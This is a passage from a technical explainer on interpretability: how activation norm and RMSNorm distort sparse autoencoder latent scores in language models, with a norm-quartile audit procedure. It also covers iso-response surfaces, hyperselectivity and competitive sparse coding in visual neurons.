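The same reasoning applies to B. If B is a high-contrast photograph that only faintly resembles the unit's preferred image, its projection of 1.8 is misleading and its low cosine describes it better. But B could also be the sum of a feature of size 1.8 along w and unrelated content of size 8.82. In that case the low cosine is misleading, because B contains exactly twice as much of the feature as an input with a projection of 0.9. The vector is identical in both cases, so a researcher can't tell them apart by applying a formula to it and has to know how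 such inputs arise.

Statistical theory gives a more exact version of this choice. Suppose an input is either pure noise or noise plus a feature of size s along w, where |w| = 1 and the noise is Gaussian with the same known variance σ² in every direction. The best evidence for the feature is the logarithm of how much more probable the input is if the feature is present:

(s w·x − s²/2) / σ²

This increases with the projection and depends on nothing else about x, so the best possible detector applies a threshold to the projection. Dividing the projection by |x| would only lose information.

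If the size of the noise is unknown and differs between inputs, as it would if each image had its own contrast setting, the best-fitting noise variance for an input x with d entries is |x|²/d without the feature. With a feature of the best-fitting size, it is |x|² sin² θ/d, because the noise then accounts only for the part of x at right angles to w. The log of the likelihood ratio between the best fits with and without the feature is −d ln(sin θ). This doesn't depend on the norm of x, and it rises with the cosine for inputs on the same side as w.

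The projection is therefore the right score for how much of a feature an input contains, provided that the rest of the input is unrelated to w and scale is comparable across inputs. The cosine is right when scale is arbitrary and the researcher wants to know what kind of input it is. A normalised score suits inputs that vary in scale and may be too faint to judge. A B-cos score suits a network in which an input's strength should count only as far as the input matches w.

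If it is unclear which of these applies, training can help decide. *Size Doesn't Matter* let an SAE learn how much its scores should depend on the input's norm. No latent learned more than half the dependence that a projection has, but the resulting scores were not better for every task or at every depth of the network.

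## How input norm distorts sparse autoencoder features

Most current language models rescale each activation vector to a standard length just before a layer uses it. An SAE or a probe usually takes the vector as input before this rescaling. A latent may therefore activate because a token's vector is long, even though the next layer's neurons barely respond to that length.

### What RMSNorm discards

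A language model keeps one residual-stream vector x for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Before a block of the model computes its update to x, most recent models apply *RMSNorm*:

RMSNorm(x) = √d (x/|x|) ⊙ g

Here d is the number of entries in x, g is a list of learned scales, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, leave out g because the weights of the next layer can absorb it. To do this for a neuron with weights v, let w = v ⊙ g. The neuron's weighted sum is then

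v·RMSNorm(x) = √d (w·x)/|x| = √d |w| cos θ

where θ is the angle between x and w. Since √d |w| is the same for every token, the neuron receives a constant times a cosine, apart from the effect of a tiny number that real models add to avoid dividing by zero.

Inputs A and B from the previous section have the same projection, 1.8, but cosines of 0.9 and 0.2. With d = 4,096 and |w| = 1, a neuron behind RMSNorm receives 57.6 for A and 12.8 for B. A researcher who projects the raw vectors onto w gets 1.8 for both, so the confusion between strength and match is mostly in the researcher's readout, not in the neuron. One objection to using cosines is that other content in the vector lowers a feature's cosine. That objection is weaker here because the other content also lowers the value the neuron receives.

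The relevant direction is w, not v. If v = (1, 1) and g = (1, 3), then w = (1, 3), which is 26.6 degrees from v.

The norm can still affect the model, because each block adds its update to the unnormalised vector x. An update of length 1 at right angles to x turns it by 26.6 degrees if x has length 2, but by only 6.3 degrees if x has length 9. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) steered language models by rotating activations until the cosine with a concept direction was 0.7. Lengthening the rotated vectors by 20% then cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8, with little effect on how strongly the concept appeared in the output. RMSNorm removes the extra length before the next block, so the benefit has to come through the later additions, probably because they turn a longer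 vector less. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a longer vector has more room for other information.

*Size Doesn't Matter*, a 2026 workshop paper by Naihin and Stambler, compares the effects of direction and norm in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers. At each of three layers, they took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts and replaced either the direction or the norm of one token's activation with that of the other. They measured how much the model's predictions changed using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. By their main figure, swapping directions had 219 times the effect of swapping norms, and the ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560 across the layers.

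These ratios depend on how large a change each swap makes. In a second test, Naihin and Stambler replaced the direction with a random one or multiplied the norm by factors from 0.5 to 5. Replacing the direction had only 2.2 times the effect of rescaling the norm at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. Two random tokens probably have fairly similar norms and very different directions, which would explain much of the ratio of 219. Direction matters more in both tests, but the second better shows the effect of large changes in norm.

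### A score that depends less on norm

To reduce the mismatch, Naihin and Stambler changed the score that an SAE's encoder computes for each latent:

sᵢ(x) = e^b |x|^a cos(x, wᵢ) + bᵢ

The encoder vector wᵢ has length 1, and the SAE first subtracts a learned constant vector from x. The score is a projection, up to a constant scale, when the exponent a is 1, and a cosine when a is 0. Training adjusts a along with the other parameters. One version of the SAE uses the same exponent for all latents, and another learns a separate exponent for each.

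The shared exponent settled at about 0.26. Leaving out the constants, inputs A and B then score

A: 2^0.26 × 0.9 = 1.08

B: 9^0.26 × 0.2 = 0.35

B would need a norm of about 650 to score as high as A, but with the ordinary projection its actual norm of 9 is enough.

The main experiment used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 500 million tokens of web text and SAEs with 65,536 latents. *BatchTopK* selected the active latents by ranking all the scores in a batch of tokens together and keeping an average of 80 per token. Long vectors have a large advantage in this ranking. Suppose a token with an ordinary norm of 100 matches one latent very well, with a cosine of 0.5, so the score is 50. A token with a norm of 10,000 reaches the same score with a cosine of only 0.005. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so about 24,500 of 65,536 randomly oriented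 latents would score above 50 on the longer token. Training can reduce this advantage by adjusting the weights and constants, but it has to do so for every affected latent.

Naihin and Stambler tested the finished SAEs on eight labelled datasets covering languages, programming languages, professions, product categories, sentiment and news topics. For each label, they picked the latent that best predicted it and measured the accuracy of a probe using only that latent.

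| Measure | Projection | Shared exponent | Exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Probe accuracy with one latent | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Probe accuracy with five latents | 0.789 | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One latent, languages only | 0.644 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| One latent, sentiment only | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.880 |
| Latents with a predictive description | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
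| Norm exponent (average) | 1 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The figures for variance, overall single-latent accuracy and exponents are averages over three training runs, which gave similar results. Much of the gain comes from languages and programming languages, but the version with an exponent per latent still led by 9.1 percentage points when these were excluded.

This lead is less certain than the close agreement suggests. Naihin and Stambler also ran shorter experiments with 50 million tokens. In three that used the same model, layer, number of latents and average number of active latents, the ordinary SAE scored 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731, a range wider than the gap in the main experiment. The cosine-based SAE scored 7 to 12 points higher each time, so the existence of a lead seems more reliable than its size.

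No latent's exponent exceeded 0.5, but this is also weaker evidence against the projection than it appears, because every exponent started at 0. At layer 27, the average exponent per latent rose from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million, so it may still have been rising when training stopped. Runs that start at a = 1 would show whether the exponent falls.

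The exponent also affects the scale of the scores the decoder receives. A score that doesn't depend on norm and has no adjustable scale is at most 1, not counting the constant bᵢ, but the decoder has to reconstruct vectors with lengths in the hundreds. An early version with such a score explained less than 1% of the variance, and 97% of its latents stopped activating within the first few thousand training steps. Some dependence on norm may therefore help the decoder recover a vector's length without making the latents better detectors.

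### Which latents respond to norm

Naihin and Stambler next looked for latents shared by the ordinary and cosine-based SAEs. They counted two latents as a match if their activities over many tokens had a correlation of at least 0.7 and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7. They found 8,661 matches and 55,789 latents that only the ordinary SAE had.

They then sorted tokens into four equal groups by norm. A latent whose activation didn't depend on norm would have about 25% of its activations in the top quartile. The unmatched latents of the ordinary SAE had 86% of their activations in that quartile, and those of the cosine-based SAE had 57%. Probes using only the matched latents differed by 2 points between the two SAEs, while probes using all latents differed by 14.9 points in the same run. Naihin and Stambler conclude that the ordinary SAE uses most of its latents to detect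 norm and fails to learn many features that the cosine-based SAE learns.

The evidence that norm interferes with the latents is strong, but a further experiment of theirs casts doubt on the claim that the features are missing. They took trained SAEs, kept the weights fixed and changed only the score:

| Weights trained with | Score used in the test | Probe accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
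| Projection | Projection | 0.694 | 0.709 |
| Projection | Cosine-based | 0.763 | 0.599 |
| Cosine-based | Cosine-based | 0.766 | 0.707 |
| Cosine-based | Projection | 0.698 | 0.612 |

Probe accuracy depended almost entirely on the score used in the test. The ordinary SAE's weights therefore already contained directions that predicted the labels about as well, but scoring by projection obscured them. The matching procedure could easily fail to detect them because it compares activities, which depend on the score. Changing the score after training doesn't give a usable SAE, since the reconstruction becomes much worse. But a researcher who only wants to know whether a latent's direction tracks a concept can recompute its scores with less dependence on norm, with almost no extra computation.

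Long vectors could also distort training by changing the weights more, since the gradient of a projection w·x with respect to w is x. To test whether this explains the gap, Naihin and Stambler divided each token's loss by its norm or by the square of its norm. Accuracy rose from 0.530 to 0.532 and 0.536, respectively, while the cosine-based SAE reached 0.648. Unequal gradients therefore explain little of the difference, which fits the result of swapping the scores.

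In another experiment, Naihin and Stambler removed the latents that best predicted a concept and measured the ratio of the effect on that concept to the unintended effects on other outputs. With two latents removed, the ratio was 8.4 for the cosine-based SAE and 5.6 for the ordinary one. With 500 removed, the ratios were 21.8 and 1.4, respectively. The intended effects stayed similar, but removing many latents from the ordinary SAE did far more damage to other outputs.

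The claim that both SAEs reconstruct equally well needs a caveat. In the top norm quartile, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the original vectors, and the variance explained was −184. Naihin and Stambler say this is compatible with an overall variance explained of 0.77 because the variance within that quartile is small. But if the ratio of 9.5 holds across the quartile, each error is at least 8.5 times as long as the original vector. Errors of that size on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors would alone lower the overall figure to about −17. The overall and quartile figures therefore probably come from different tokens or different formulas.

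### Limits of the cosine-based score

Automated interpretation most directly challenges the description of the unmatched latents as norm detectors. A language model read the texts that most activated each latent, wrote a description, and used it to predict where the latent would be active in new text. The predictions succeeded for about a fifth of the latents in every SAE. If most of the ordinary SAE's latents responded only to norm, we might expect a lower success rate for that SAE. Naihin and Stambler acknowledge that the unmatched latents may carry information that correlates with norm and that their eight datasets don't test. They also found that both kinds of SAE had a clean latent for Python code and another for French text, so the benefit appears in averages over many concepts rather than in the most obvious ones.

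The ordinary SAE beat the version with an exponent per latent only on the sentiment task. Naihin and Stambler suggest that the norm carries useful information about sentiment, but two results make that doubtful. The version with a shared exponent slightly outperformed the ordinary SAE on the same task. Also, when Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes on the norm alone in seven language models, the probes performed near chance on both of their sentiment datasets. The sentiment figures for the SAEs come from a single training run, so the ordinary SAE's advantage could also be due to chance.

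The gain was only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model. Within the Qwen3 family, it averaged 5.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 11.7 for the 4-billion model and 9.2 for the 8-billion model. Larger models seem to benefit more, though the gain doesn't rise steadily with size. The cosine-based SAE was also more sensitive to random changes in norm. When Naihin and Stambler trained with norms multiplied by random factors between 0.5 and 2, its explained variance fell by 4.5 to 5.8%, compared with 1.8 to 3.4% for the ordinary SAE.

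In three older models that use LayerNorm, the advantage disappeared at deep layers. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries before rescaling it. Naihin and Stambler suggest that this subtraction preserves some information about magnitude, but doubling a vector x also doubles its average, so LayerNorm's output stays the same. If x̄ is x after the subtraction, a neuron behind LayerNorm receives a constant times the cosine between x̄ and its weights, plus a fixed term. A better explanation may be that the SAE computes its cosine with x rather than x̄. For example, (11, 9) and (101, 99) are about 5 degrees apart, but both become (1, −1) after subtraction. Naihin and Stambler did not test the cause directly and leave it open.

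No independent replication of the whole comparison seems to have appeared yet. The closest evidence comes from an ordinary SAE that another group had trained on the same model. Naihin and Stambler found that it failed in the same way on long vectors, with an explained variance of −136 in the top quartile. This makes it less likely that an error in their own training caused the failure, but it doesn't test the benefit of the new score.

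### Massive activations

The unmatched latents of the ordinary SAE were active on tokens with an average norm of 9,689, about 48 times the average for all tokens. Ordinary variation in norm is unlikely to produce such a high average, but language models are known to contain a few very large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in each internal state it examined in LLaMA2-7B were massive, often several orders of magnitude above the median. In LLaMA2-13B, they occurred in two fixed dimensions and only at the first token.

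Sun and colleagues traced these *massive activations* through several models. In Qwen3-8B, they enter the residual stream at layer 7 and remain until the last two layers, including at layer 18, where Naihin and Stambler trained their SAEs. A token's position matters far more than its meaning, since 99.93% of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's vocabulary produce massive activations when they come first in a text. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them. Many of the supposed norm detectors may therefore respond to first tokens and punctuation. Repeating the comparison without those tokens would show how much of the advantage remains.

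RMSNorm shrinks a vector with massive activations to the usual length, but the few large entries still dominate its direction. Sun and colleagues found that different tokens with massive activations become nearly the same vector after normalisation. Cosine scoring limits how high such a token can score, but the token will still activate any latent that points along the dominant dimensions.

Researchers disagree about whether models need these values. Sun and colleagues found that an extra normalisation step after each block reduced the largest values from 3,818 to 520 in a model trained from scratch, without making its predictions worse. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave two small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outlier reappeared in that channel. The paper takes this as evidence that massive activations have a function. A researcher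 who drops these tokens from an analysis should say so, since they may be part of how the model works.

### Probes and scores on raw activations

A trained probe may handle norm better than an SAE because training on labels pushes it to ignore irrelevant variation. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this on seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using datasets for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Probes had nearly the same accuracy at every layer whether they were trained on raw activations or on activations rescaled to length 1, and the norm alone was close to useless. For concepts like these, a probe's success doesn't seem to depend on norm.

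When someone uses a direction w to score every token in a text, one very large entry in a token's activation vector can dominate its score. If a first token has an entry of 10,000 and w has a weight of only 0.02 on that dimension, the entry adds 200 to the projection. The highest-scoring tokens could then be almost all first tokens, and reversing the sign of that weight would send them all to the bottom.

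The same problem can affect the direction itself. Suppose a researcher averages activations over whole texts, and one dimension is 10,000 at the first token and near zero elsewhere. Its average is about 1,000 for a 10-token text and 100 for a 100-token text. If positive reviews tend to be shorter than negative ones, the difference between the class means will mostly reflect text length. Researchers can avoid this by comparing activations at one later position or by leaving the first token out of the average.

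Rescaling each vector doesn't remove a large component that all the vectors share. The inputs (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99 although their contents differ completely. Subtracting their mean leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how such a component can disable latents. With μ as the mean activation, each projection splits into two parts:

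w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

If the first part is −20 and the second varies with a standard deviation of 2, the latent almost never activates at the start of training. With identical settings, almost no latents died on GPT-2, while over 70% died on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. Subtracting the mean eliminated the deaths caused by these outliers in every model tested.

Dividing all of a layer's activations by a single number makes layers comparable. This matters because training SAEs on several layers at once can give very different numbers of active latents in each, as the forum post *normalizing sparse autoencoders* reports. But the division doesn't change relative lengths within a layer, so a token whose activation is 48 times longer than average stays 48 times longer.

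### An audit by norm quartile

Pooling all tokens can make a norm detector look like a concept detector. If a concept is present in 90 of 100 long vectors and 10 of 100 short ones, a detector that is active for every long vector and no short one is right in 180 of 200 cases, or 90%. Yet within either group, its output is the same for every token, so it can't distinguish tokens with the concept from those without it. Naihin and Stambler found a milder version of this problem in their own work when they tested whether a latent's cosine or its projection better predicted the effect of removing its direction from the model. The cosine was the better predictor for 80 to 87% of latents over all tokens, but for only about 40 to 70% within a single norm quartile.

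An existing SAE or probe can be checked for this with a few thousand texts:

1. Record each token's norm and position at the point where the SAE or probe takes its input. If the SAE subtracts a constant vector, measure the norm after the subtraction.
2. Put first tokens and any others with massive activations in a separate group, then divide the rest into quartiles by norm.
3. For each latent, compute the share of its activations in each group. A share far above 25% in the top quartile is a reason to look further.
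4. Divide each score by the token's norm, leaving out any added constant, and rank the tokens again. If the top examples change, write the label from examples in all four quartiles.
5. For a probe, measure accuracy on each class within each quartile. Then train one probe on the norm alone and another on rescaled activations. A high score for the norm alone means that the labels are correlated with length.
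6. For an SAE, compare the length of the reconstruction with the length of the original in each quartile. A ratio far from 1 reveals errors that the overall average may hide.

The third step has no established cut-off, and a concentration in the top quartile doesn't prove that a latent lacks content, because some concepts may occur on tokens with long vectors. In image models, patches of plain background often acquire very large norms. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) describes earlier findings that these patches lose detail about their own part of the image but contain information about the whole image, which can be classified more accurately from them than from ordinary patches. A latent that is active only on such patches could therefore represent the overall scene.

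Analysing the long vectors separately is more informative than discarding them. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) did this for the image model DINOv2, training separate SAEs on high-norm patches, ordinary patches and *register tokens*, which are extra tokens that belong to no part of the image. It then interpreted each group's latents and measured the effects of removing them. If a latent still distinguishes between kinds of content among vectors of similar length, norm alone cannot explain its activity.

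## Mapping the inputs that give equal responses

A unit's direction predicts which inputs raise its response, but knowing which inputs leave the response unchanged is often just as useful. The set of all inputs that give a unit the same response is called an *iso-response surface*. In a space of two pixels, it is a curve, like a contour line on a map. Researchers can use the surface's shape to test the LN model without knowing the response curve.

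### Why the surfaces of an LN unit are flat

Let x be any input to an LN unit, and let e be a change at right angles to the filter, so that w·e = 0. Then

f(w·(x + e)) = f(w·x + w·e) = f(w·x)

The response stays the same however large e is. Inputs with equal projections therefore form a flat surface perpendicular to w, with one dimension fewer than the input space. If the curve f rises everywhere, each response comes from exactly one of these surfaces. If f is a parabola, two parallel surfaces give the same response. If f has a threshold, every input on one side of a flat boundary gives a response of zero.

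Conversely, if all of a unit's iso-response surfaces are flat and parallel, its response depends only on position along the line perpendicular to them, so it is an LN unit.

The response of an LN unit that receives 256 pixels thus stays the same when the input changes along any of 255 independent directions. For the toy edge detector with w = (−1, −1, 1, 1), one of these directions is (1, −1, 0, 0). Adding ten times this vector to the sharp edge gives (9, −11, 1, 1), which hardly looks like an edge, but the response is still 4.

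### Surfaces that bend away from the origin or towards it

The directions v = (1, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8) are 53 degrees apart. The table compares three units, which take the mean, the minimum and the maximum of the projections v·x and g·x.

| Input | v·x | g·x | Mean | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between v and g, length 1: (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
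| The same plus a perpendicular step of length 1: (0.45, 1.34) | 0.45 | 1.34 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| The same minus that step: (1.34, −0.45) | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

The mean is an LN unit with filter (0.8, 0.4), so the perpendicular steps don't change its response. The same steps halve the second unit's response. The input must then be twice as strong to restore it, so the unit's contours bend away from the origin. The third unit's response rises with these steps, so a weaker input keeps it constant and its contours bend towards the origin.

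Curvature away from the origin is associated with *hyperselectivity*, in which a unit's response falls as the input moves away from the preferred input in a perpendicular direction. *Bio-inspired Min-Nets Improve the Performance and Robustness of Deep Networks* (2022), which builds image-recognition networks from units that take the smaller of two projections, defines a unit with response f and preferred input x* as hyperselective if there is some change o, with x*·o = 0, for which f(x* + o) < f(x*).

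Equal-response contours that curve towards the origin indicate tolerance. For inputs of length 1, the third unit's response is 1 at both v and g and at least 0.89 between them, whereas the response of an LN unit with filter v falls from 1 at v to 0.6 at g. Golden, Vilankar and colleagues (2016) make the same division for neurons in *Conjectures regarding the nonlinear geometry of visual neurons*. They link curvature towards the origin to invariance, and curvature away from it to several effects that a classical receptive field doesn't predict. A unit can have both kinds of curvature, because hyperselectivity requires only one perpendicular change that lowers the response. For example, a complex cell might tolerate a shift in its preferred stripes but respond less when another pattern appears on top of them.

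The first two units in the table have the same best input at any given strength, but only the second is hyperselective. *Selectivity, hyperselectivity, and the tuning of V1 neurons* (Vilankar and Field, 2017) uses this difference to separate two meanings of "selective", neither of which determines the other. *Classic selectivity* concerns which stimulus drives a neuron best, and *hyperselectivity* concerns how quickly the response drops as the stimulus changes from that one.

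Confusing them can also lead to a wrong estimate of the best stimulus. Suppose a physiologist maps the second unit by lighting one pixel at a time. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give responses of 0.6 and 0, so the map points along (1, 0), which is 26.6 degrees from the true best input. The same procedure gives the right answer for the mean, with responses of 0.8 and 0.4. Vilankar and Field find this kind of systematic error when they measure simulated hyperselective neurons with spots or gratings. Their talk *Gabor limits and hyper-selectivity in the tuning of V1 neurons* reports a typical error of 40 degrees in a sparse coding network with four times as many units as pixels.

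Hyperselectivity also allows tuning that no linear filter can have. A linear filter can't be both compact in space and narrow in its range of spatial frequencies, a trade-off known as the Gabor-Heisenberg limit. Vilankar and Field show that curved surfaces let a neuron break this limit, and even let it be narrowly tuned to a stimulus that contains a broad range of frequencies. Narrow tuning therefore doesn't reliably indicate what the preferred stimulus looks like.

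### Measuring the curvature

Nobody can map a surface with 255 dimensions in full, so researchers cut it with planes. The following procedure is close to the one in Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*:

1. Scale the unit's filter to length 1 and use it as the first axis, ŵ.
2. Choose a second direction q and subtract the part that lies along the filter, q − (q·ŵ)ŵ. Scale the remainder to length 1 and use it as the second axis, ν.
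3. Build inputs pŵ + yν for a grid of values of p and y centred on the origin, and record the responses.
4. Draw contours through points with equal responses.
5. On the side where p is positive, fit p = c + ty + κy² to each contour. A positive κ means that the contour bends away from the origin, and a negative κ means that it bends towards it.
6. Hold p constant and fit the response as y varies. This measures how much a perpendicular change weakens the response.
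7. Repeat with other second directions.

The fifth and sixth steps measure related but different quantities. The normalised unit r = (w·x)²/(1 + |x|²), with |w| = 1, gives 0.5 at p = 1, y = 0. The contour through that point is p = √(1 + y²), which is close to 1 + 0.5y² for small y, so κ = 0.5. With p held at 1, the response is close to 0.5 − 0.25y² for small y. Both coefficients of y² would be zero for an LN unit.

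The fitted κ depends on the size of the grid. At y = 3, this contour is at p = 3.16, while the parabola 1 + 0.5y² is at 5.5. A fit over a wide grid therefore gives a smaller κ than a fit near the axis. Values of κ are comparable between units only if the grids cover the same range relative to each unit's normal inputs.

The tilt t is worth keeping in the fit because it reveals an error in the first axis. If the estimated filter is 10 degrees off within the plane, an LN unit's contours are still straight, but they tilt by 10 degrees and t has a magnitude of 0.18. The response then falls on one side of the axis and rises on the other, so someone who looked at only one side could mistake the tilt for hyperselectivity.

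The shape of the contours can depend on the plane chosen. For the energy model of a complex cell, the plane through its two filters gives circles, while a plane through one filter and an unrelated direction gives straight lines. A bent contour in one plane is enough to reject the LN model, but a straight contour is evidence about that plane only. Even straight contours in several planes don't rule out bent ones elsewhere. The unit r = x₁ + x₂x₃ has straight contours in the plane of pixels 1 and 2 and in the plane of pixels 1 and 3. Its contours bend in the plane of pixel 1 and the diagonal between pixels 2 and 3, because a step of length y along that diagonal adds y²/2 to the response.

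Paiton and colleagues chose the second direction, q, in two ways. In "comparison" planes, q was the weight vector of another unit in the same layer, so the two units were likely to compete, while in "random" planes it was a random vector. Random planes show less curvature but are more representative of the whole surface. In 256 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.06 with any particular competitor, so moving along it hardly activates that competitor.

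### Closed-loop experiments on real neurons

Physiologists usually don't know the curve that turns a neuron's combined input into spikes, and this can defeat simpler tests. Consider two neurons that receive inputs of strength s₁ and s₂:

r = (s₁ + s₂)²

r = s₁² + s₂²

Each input alone, at strength 1, gives a response of 1 in both neurons. Together they give 4 in the first neuron and 2 in the second. A classic test of linearity compares the response to both inputs with the sum of the responses to each. It classifies the second neuron as linear and the first as nonlinear, which is incorrect for how both neurons combine their inputs, since the first adds its inputs and only then squares the result.

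The contours give the right answer. The inputs that evoke a response of 4 lie on the straight line s₁ + s₂ = 2 for the first neuron and on a circle of radius 2 for the second. Gollisch and Herz (2012), in *The iso-response method*, explain the general principle with the model

r = N₂(N₁(s₁) + N₁(s₂))

where N₁ acts before the inputs combine and N₂ is the output curve. If N₂ rises everywhere, equal responses mean equal sums inside the brackets, whatever its shape. The contour's shape therefore depends only on N₁. This immunity would fail if N₂ rose and then fell, because two different sums could then give the same response, or if the neuron's output curve drifted during the recording.

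Finding equal responses requires a *closed-loop* experiment, in which a computer counts the spikes after each stimulus and uses the count to choose the next stimulus. The computer fixes the ratio of s₁ to s₂, raises or lowers their strength until the response reaches a target, then moves to another ratio. The search can start near the origin, which avoids fatiguing the cell with strong stimuli.

Gollisch and Herz used the method to decide between rival accounts of the locust ear. They played pairs of pure tones and adjusted the two amplitudes until a receptor cell fired 175 times per second. The amplitude pairs that produced this rate lay on an ellipse, as expected if the cell responds to sound energy, which is a weighted sum of the squared amplitudes. They would have lain on a straight line if the cell responded to summed amplitude. With two very brief clicks instead of tones, the contours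 were nearly straight when the clicks were close together and nearly circular when they were further apart, because the eardrum adds close clicks linearly before the receptor squares the result.

In Bölinger and Gollisch's recordings from the salamander retina, the two inputs were the contrasts in the two halves of a ganglion cell's receptive field. For most cells, which responded to dimming, the contours were roughly circular where both halves darkened. When one half brightened instead, that half had almost no effect. A minority of cells, which Bölinger and Gollisch named homogeneity detectors, had a notch in the contour because they needed unusually little contrast when both halves darkened equally. The notched contours bend away from the origin, while the circular ones bend towards it. The older test with reversing gratings would not have separated the two types of cell, because both would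 count as nonlinear.

Some units in monkey visual cortex are closer to the LN model. De and Horwitz (2022), in *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons*, recorded 98 neurons in two awake monkeys. They used the spike-triggered average to find two parts of each receptive field that preferred different colours or brightness, then varied the contrast in each part until the neuron reached a target firing rate. For each neuron, they compared how well a straight line and a quadratic curve predicted points left out of the fit. On their index, zero means that the two did equally well, and positive values mean that the curve did better. The median was −0.01 for 26 simple cells, 0.10 for 25 cells that compare colours across space, and 0.28 for the other 47.

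This is good evidence that many simple cells add up the parts of their receptive field almost linearly. It doesn't show whether they are hyperselective, because both axes of the plane came from the neuron's average. A pattern outside that plane, such as stripes at another orientation, could still suppress the response. Weak stimuli can also hide curvature, as De and Horwitz point out, because a small enough piece of any smooth curve looks straight.

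### Sparse coding and competition between units

One well-studied source of curvature is competition between units that could each account for the same input. *Sparse coding* describes an image s as a sum of directions Φ_k from a large set, called a dictionary, while keeping the total activity low. It looks for the outputs a_k that minimise

½ |s − Σ a_k Φ_k|² + λ Σ |a_k|

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. An SAE has similar aims but computes its code in a single pass through an encoder. Here a network has to search for the code, and the *locally competitive algorithm* (LCA), which Rozell and colleagues proposed in 2008, does so as follows:

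1. Each unit computes its drive, b_k = Φ_k·s, which is an ordinary projection.
2. Each unit has an internal state u_k, comparable to a nerve cell's membrane voltage, which the drive pushes up.
3. A unit becomes active when its state passes the threshold λ. Its output is a_k = max(0, u_k − λ).
4. Every active unit inhibits every other unit in proportion to its output and to the overlap of their directions, Φ_k·Φ_n. (A negative overlap excites instead.)
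5. The states change according to τ du_k/dt = b_k − Σ (Φ_k·Φ_n) a_n − u_k, where the sum covers the other units and τ sets the speed, until they settle.

In this example, two units have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. The threshold is 0.1. Every input in the table has a projection of 1.2 onto the first direction.

| Input | Drive of unit 1 | Drive of unit 2 | Output of unit 1 | Output of unit 2 | LN unit, max(0, x₁ − 0.1) |
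|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, −1.6) | 1.2 | −0.56 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.72 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| (1.2, 0.5) | 1.2 | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| (1.2, 1) | 1.2 | 1.52 | 0.39 | 1.19 | 1.1 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

For the input (1.2, 0), unit 1's output settles at 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. It inhibits unit 2 by 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66, so unit 2's state is 0.72 − 0.66 = 0.06, below the threshold. For (1.2, 1.6), unit 2's output settles at 1.9 and inhibits unit 1 by 1.14, so unit 1 has a state of 0.06 and an output of 0. This second input is twice (0.6, 0.8), so unit 2 can represent it alone. An LN unit with the same filter and threshold as unit 1 would give 1.1 for both inputs.

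This pair also consists of a well-matched input and a strong one. The well-matched input has a norm of 1.2 and a cosine of 1 with unit 1's direction, and the strong input has a norm of 2 and a cosine of 0.6. With competition, unit 1 responds differently to the two inputs, but its output still depends on input strength. Doubling the well-matched input to (2.4, 0) raises the output to 2.3.

While both units are active, the output of unit 1 is

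a₁ = x₁ − 0.75x₂ − 0.0625

Unit 1's filter is now (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to unit 2's direction, so adding more of unit 2's pattern doesn't change a₁. The subtraction works like the one that cancelled the heartbeat in the two-channel recording. It also means that unit 1 has no single filter. The filter is (1, 0) when unit 2 is inactive and (1, −0.75) when unit 2 is active, but unit 1's contribution to the reconstruction always lies along (1, 0).

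The contour bends on only one side. The input (1.2, −1.6) is 53 degrees from unit 1's direction, but unit 1 still gives a response of 1.1 because no other unit in this small network represents that input better. Hyperselectivity from competition therefore depends on the other units in the dictionary. A network with more units has competitors on more sides, which helps explain why Vilankar and Field found that curvature increased with the ratio of units to pixels.

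### What competition does to selectivity

Paiton and colleagues tested whether this curvature is widespread in LCA networks with 512, 1,024 and 2,560 units, trained on 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images. In each network they chose 100 units at random and measured each one's response on 300 comparison planes and 300 random ones, using 900 inputs per plane, or 54 million per network. In nearly all the planes relevant to the data, the contours bent away from the origin and perpendicular changes to the input lowered the response. Both effects grew with the number of units.

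Paiton and colleagues then tested whether the curvature makes units more selective, starting with gratings. LCA units were more sharply tuned to orientation than units in two comparison networks without competition, one linear and one that applied a smooth nonlinear function after each projection. The curvature may not explain this difference, because the three networks had learned different weights, and a long, thin linear filter can be narrowly tuned to gratings without any curvature. Paiton and colleagues point out that a strong pattern without any orientation can drive such a filter as much as a moderate pattern at its preferred orientation.

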